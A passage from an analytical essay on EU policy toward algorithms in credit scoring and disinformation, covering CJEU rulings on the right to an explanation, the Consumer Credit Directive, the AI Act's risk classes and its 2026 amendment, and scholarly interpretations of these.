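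In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

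The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody could give the applicant an explanation, because the bureau would have made no decision and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked. The test is therefore how much the lender relies on the score, much as in the three-level framework that Wijermars and Makhortykh borrow.

A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the company has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be enough to tell the customer how different data about them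 would have changed the outcome. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

This gave the right to an explanation a stronger legal basis. Parliament had cited recital 71 of the GDPR in support of it in 2017, but a recital is part of a law's preamble and isn't binding by itself. The Court based the right on the article that gives people access to information about the use of their data.

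Both rulings partly vindicate the Commission, which had pointed to the GDPR as a safeguard in 2018. The law does protect people from opaque credit scores, but it took more than five years for a court to establish that it covered a bureau like SCHUFA. Lenders and borrowers reading the Action Plan in 2018 couldn't have known that it would.

The Consumer Credit Directive adopted in 2023, which applies from 20 November 2026, is more explicit. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay a loan, the borrower can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review of the decision. This right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Lenders must also tell people when a personalised offer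 is based on automated processing, which partly answers Parliament's worry about dynamic pricing.

The directive also bars lenders from using social networks as a source when they assess a borrower. In the 2017 consultation, Commission officials had described social media data as helping new companies build their own credit scores and compete with banks.

The answer is now reasonably clear for consumer credit. The lender has to explain and review its assessment, and a credit bureau is responsible for its score if the lender relies on it heavily. National courts still have to decide how heavy that reliance must be. The AI Act adds separate duties for credit-scoring systems. The directive covers only credit, so a driver who loses affordable insurance because of a sensor in the car has to look for help in other laws, starting with the GDPR.

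## Why do the two visions differ, and what does that mean for European AI law?

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that different officials were writing about different subjects. Wijermars and Makhortykh think there are deeper reasons too, and they suggest several in their conclusion. They present these as interpretations and don't test them.

### Who gains from algorithms?

Social media algorithms can give people a far larger audience than they would otherwise have. Activists in authoritarian states have used this to get around state-controlled media. Wijermars and Makhortykh argue that groups hostile to democracy now use it too, which leaves EU officials reacting to a technology that helps their opponents. In finance, algorithms are part of the EU's own plan for growth, so officials promote them.

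This explanation fits the Action Plan of December 2018, which focused mostly on Russia. But algorithms also help challengers in finance, where start-ups use them to take customers from established banks, and the Commission welcomed that competition. The difference seems to depend on whether officials want the incumbents to keep their place, and they are understandably happier to see a bank lose customers than an elected parliament lose public trust. The explanation also doesn't fit the April 2018 Communication well, because it put much of the blame on the platforms' business model, and large platforms are hardly challengers.

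### Legal powers and old rules

The EU has extensive powers over the single market and much weaker ones over the limits of legitimate speech. Wijermars and Makhortykh suggest that this made officials bolder about finance, and it probably helps explain why the Commission started with a voluntary code for platforms.

The EU's weak powers over speech don't fully explain the difference. The EU later based the DSA on its power to harmonise national laws for the internal market, as Farrand points out in *The ordoliberal internet?* (2023). That power already existed in 2018, so the EU could have proposed binding duties for platforms then. Weak powers over speech also didn't prevent it from describing a healthy public debate in a non-binding policy paper. Officials may have avoided this for political rather than legal reasons, because they feared looking like censors.

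The EU had also long regulated finance, and its rules became stricter after the 2008 crisis. Officials could therefore assume that existing law would deal with much of the harm. Wijermars and Makhortykh call this assumption misguided for automated decisions, since social media companies had to follow the same privacy law and the EU still had to fight discrimination on their platforms. The later credit-scoring rulings make the assumption look somewhat better than it did in 2022.

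But long-standing financial rules explain only why officials felt safe, not why they were enthusiastic. The 2008 crisis could just as easily have made them wary of complicated financial models. EU papers on banking from 2009 would be a useful comparison, because finance was then both heavily regulated and in an emergency. If those papers also mainly aimed to restore lost stability, the emergency would explain more of the difference between the two visions than the subject does.

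### Crisisification

The political scientist Mark Rhinard uses the term "crisisification" to describe a change in how the EU makes policy. Wijermars and Makhortykh quote him as saying that it involves a "determined focus on finding the next urgent event". Officials put speed first, reconsider which actors matter and tell new stories about what the EU is for. They also tend to choose technical solutions, which let them act while keeping divisive questions out of politics.

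Member states can, for example, agree to build an alert system for disinformation without agreeing on who should decide what is true. On FinTech, by contrast, the Commission mostly followed the usual steps, including a public consultation before the plan. Wijermars and Makhortykh think this difference explains why the FinTech documents describe a future to work towards, while the disinformation documents concentrate on stopping a danger.

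However, the Commission also consulted on disinformation, in what looks much like the ordinary process. It set up an expert group and held a public consultation that drew 2,986 replies before publishing its Communication in April 2018.

Crisisification may therefore explain the changes within disinformation policy better than it explains the contrast with finance. In April, after a consultation, the Commission looked at underlying causes. In December, with European elections approaching, it focused on hostile states and early warning. Rhinard's idea would predict this shift, but two documents are a small sample. The EU's foreign policy chief co-signed the second, so the change could also reflect who was writing.

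### What could nine documents show about causes?

Finance and disinformation differ in all these respects at once. Any of the explanations would produce roughly the same nine documents, so researchers can't tell from the documents which is right or how much each contributes. To separate the explanations, they would need to study more fields, such as a speech issue without an emergency. They could also follow one policy through its drafts and ask its writers why they added or removed passages.

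Farrand tries to show how an idea makes some policies seem reasonable and others unthinkable, which is probably as much as documents alone can support. He rejects claims of the form "X deterministically caused Y".

### Was disinformation a market problem all along?

Farrand traces ordoliberalism, a German school of economic thought, through Commission documents from the 1970s to the DSA. Ordoliberals want the state to write and enforce the rules of competition but leave companies free to decide how to act within them.

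In the 1990s, an expert group from the private sector told the EU that in the information society "the market will drive". The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 then shielded online services from liability for what users posted, provided they removed illegal material once they knew about it. After Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, the Commission increasingly described disinformation as a security threat and the platforms as part of the problem. But the EU still set the aims and let companies work out how to meet them. Farrand calls this approach "regulated self-regulation" and still finds it in the DSA, under which the largest platforms assess their own risks and choose their own auditors.

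If Farrand is right, the disinformation documents did contain a vision of the future, an orderly market in which responsible companies police themselves. That vision would be much closer to the FinTech one than Wijermars and Makhortykh suggest. It would also explain why officials who compared disinformation to warfare responded with a voluntary code.

Farrand counts both light rules and strict duties for dominant companies as ordoliberal, so it's hard to say what evidence would count against his account. A rival explanation is the EU's legal powers. If officials can act on platforms mainly through internal market law, they will describe disinformation as a market problem whatever they believe about economics.

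Wijermars and Makhortykh cite Bennett's 2021 proposal, published in *Internet Policy Review*, to use theories behind financial regulation against disinformation in recommender systems. The comparison makes some sense, since bank supervisors are used to companies that understand their own models far better than any outsider does. It also doesn't contradict the study, because officials can imagine two fields quite differently even if both need similar supervision.

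But finance also provides examples of what to avoid. Farrand notes that when a company chooses its own auditor, the auditor may become too friendly towards it, and compares this to failures of oversight before the 2008 financial crisis.

### One law for both fields

Wijermars and Makhortykh name the proposed DSA and Digital Markets Act as future tests but don't discuss the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. Applying their contrast to it is therefore an inference. The AI Act is a good test because it covers finance and social media with one set of rules. If the two visions differed only because separate groups of officials wrote about them, a shared law might bring them together.

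The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on a list of high-risk uses. Some other systems only have to be transparent, and most face few duties or none. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives credit scoring for loans as an example of high risk. Here is how the law applies to four systems, two from each field:

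| System | Risk class | Main duties under the Act | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's credit-scoring model | High risk | The developer manages risks, checks the training data for bias, documents the model and allows for human oversight. The lender assesses its effect on fundamental rights before using it | Developer and lender, usually to the national financial supervisor |
| A bank's fraud detector | Not high risk, because the credit-scoring entry exempts the detection of financial fraud | Little beyond supporting staff's knowledge of AI | The bank, mainly under financial and privacy law |
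| A platform's disinformation classifier | Not on the high-risk list | Little beyond supporting staff's knowledge of AI | The platform, to the Commission, mainly under the DSA |
| A deepfake generator | Transparency duties, with a ban on some sexual content | The developer marks the output so that software can recognise it. Organisations that use it disclose deepfakes | Developer and user, to national authorities or the Commission's AI Office |

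The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only for high-risk uses, and fraud detection is exempt from that category. If a bank's software wrongly flags a customer as a criminal and freezes their account, the customer has to rely on privacy law or complain to the bank, even though this could hurt them more than a refused loan. The exemption looks like a remnant of the hopeful view of FinTech, in which catching criminals is simply a benefit. It also has a practical justification, since criminals could use detailed explanations to avoid detection.

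Under the 2026 amendment to the Act, companies may in exceptional cases use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, to find and correct discrimination, even in systems that aren't high-risk. A platform might use such data to check whether its classifier removes more true posts from one political side, but it doesn't have to.

The Act's rules on deepfakes cover where content comes from and mostly don't address whether it is true. A fake video of a minister confessing to a crime can be legal under the Act if it is labelled, although defamation law may still apply. The disclosure duty also doesn't cover people acting privately, so an anonymous user who makes a fake at home doesn't have to label it. The developer's marking may survive in such a fake, so the developer's duty to mark content is probably more useful against disinformation.

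The law's biggest gap on disinformation is recommender systems. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to put those of very large social media platforms on the same high-risk list as credit scoring, but the final law left them out. The list does include AI intended to influence how people vote, but a feed designed to hold attention doesn't obviously count.

So the shared law still treats the two fields quite differently, but it is now stricter on finance, where officials were most hopeful, than on disinformation, where they were most worried. Finance has the strictest duties of the four systems, which protect the borrowers whom the FinTech plan had neglected. For disinformation, the law requires labels and refers the matter to the DSA.

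This may have more to do with how the Act defines harm than with the two visions. Most uses on the high-risk list involve a decision about one person, such as a loan, a job or an exam result. Disinformation harms public debate as a whole, and it's much harder to identify who a ranking algorithm has harmed.

### The 2026 amendment

The strict duties for credit scoring don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, along with those for other listed high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus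 on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later.

Under the new consumer credit rules, a borrower can already ask a lender to explain and review an automated assessment. The delay postpones the duties to test and document the model before anyone uses it. Some models may be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Lenders will probably argue that retraining a model on recent data isn't a significant change.

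The duties on deepfakes came sooner. AI generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had to start marking their output by 2 December, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The duty to disclose deepfakes wasn't postponed. A ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, also began on 2 December. It can apply to a general-purpose generator if such material is a foreseeable result and the developer hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

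Much of the amendment reads like the FinTech plan of 2018. Its title includes the word "simplification", and in the preamble the European Parliament and Council aim to "enhance competitiveness and innovation" by giving companies technical standards that cover several laws at once. They justify the delay differently, saying that the standards and national authorities weren't ready and that keeping the original date would have raised costs.

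The amendment also expands the use of regulatory sandboxes, which the Commission had promoted for FinTech. Every member state must have access to an AI sandbox by August 2027, and the AI Office may open another for the systems it supervises. Those systems now include AI built into very large platforms, so a platform could in principle test a disinformation classifier in a sandbox. In this respect, the hopeful approach to finance has spread to social media.

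Different authorities still supervise platforms and banks, however. The AI Office checks AI on the largest platforms, starting with the risk assessments companies already prepare under the DSA, while national financial supervisors generally keep responsibility for banks. The AI Office also gained powers to inspect company premises and impose fines, so the changes are not purely deregulatory.

Critics disagree about whether the amendment went too far or not far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" despite the talk of competitiveness. She thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. That seems about right for credit scoring, since the delay leaves the main duties in place.

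### How do newer studies read EU AI policy?

Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, see the amendment as continuing in a direction the EU had already taken. They compared the AI Act with the 2019 ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission and the 2025 voluntary code for general-purpose AI. For each text they asked, among other things, what future it describes, whom it makes responsible and whether it presents AI as a problem or a solution.

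Oleart and Flores Moleón found a gradual change. The 2019 guidelines covered public participation and the environment, and warned that ethics means more than ticking boxes. The 2025 code mostly covered documentation and technical risk management. The AI Act presents AI as useful in almost every part of society, with risks that rules can control. They conclude that the EU has adopted the technosolutionism of large technology companies and relies on those companies to help enforce its rules.

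They are right that the Act is optimistic about AI, but "technosolutionism" is a strange description of a law that bans some uses of AI outright. They also emphasize that the Act refers to "providers and deployers" and never to Big Tech, but laws normally assign duties by role, so this wording is weak evidence of what lawmakers had in mind. Because Flores Moleón also wrote the earlier study of the disinformation code, the two studies are not independent evidence of technosolutionism.

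Their results suggest that one law now combines the hope expressed in the FinTech documents with the fear expressed in the disinformation documents. But none of the three texts they studied is about a particular sector, so they couldn't have found any remaining difference between finance and disinformation.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) describe the AI Act in almost the opposite way. They associate it with critical scholars who worry about bias, surveillance and exploitation, and who tend to oppose large technology companies. They say this only in passing, in a study of three manifestos about AI, so it's weak evidence about the Act. Still, it shows how differently researchers can interpret the vision behind the same law.

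Wijermars and Makhortykh also summarise a 2023 study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft AI Act. Bakiner found that companies, campaigners and other respondents had conflicting ideas of what AI is and how far the law should steer it, and that they often disagreed with the lawmakers too. This is a problem for anyone who infers a single vision from an EU document, as Wijermars and Makhortykh do, because people can endorse a compromise without sharing a vision of the future.
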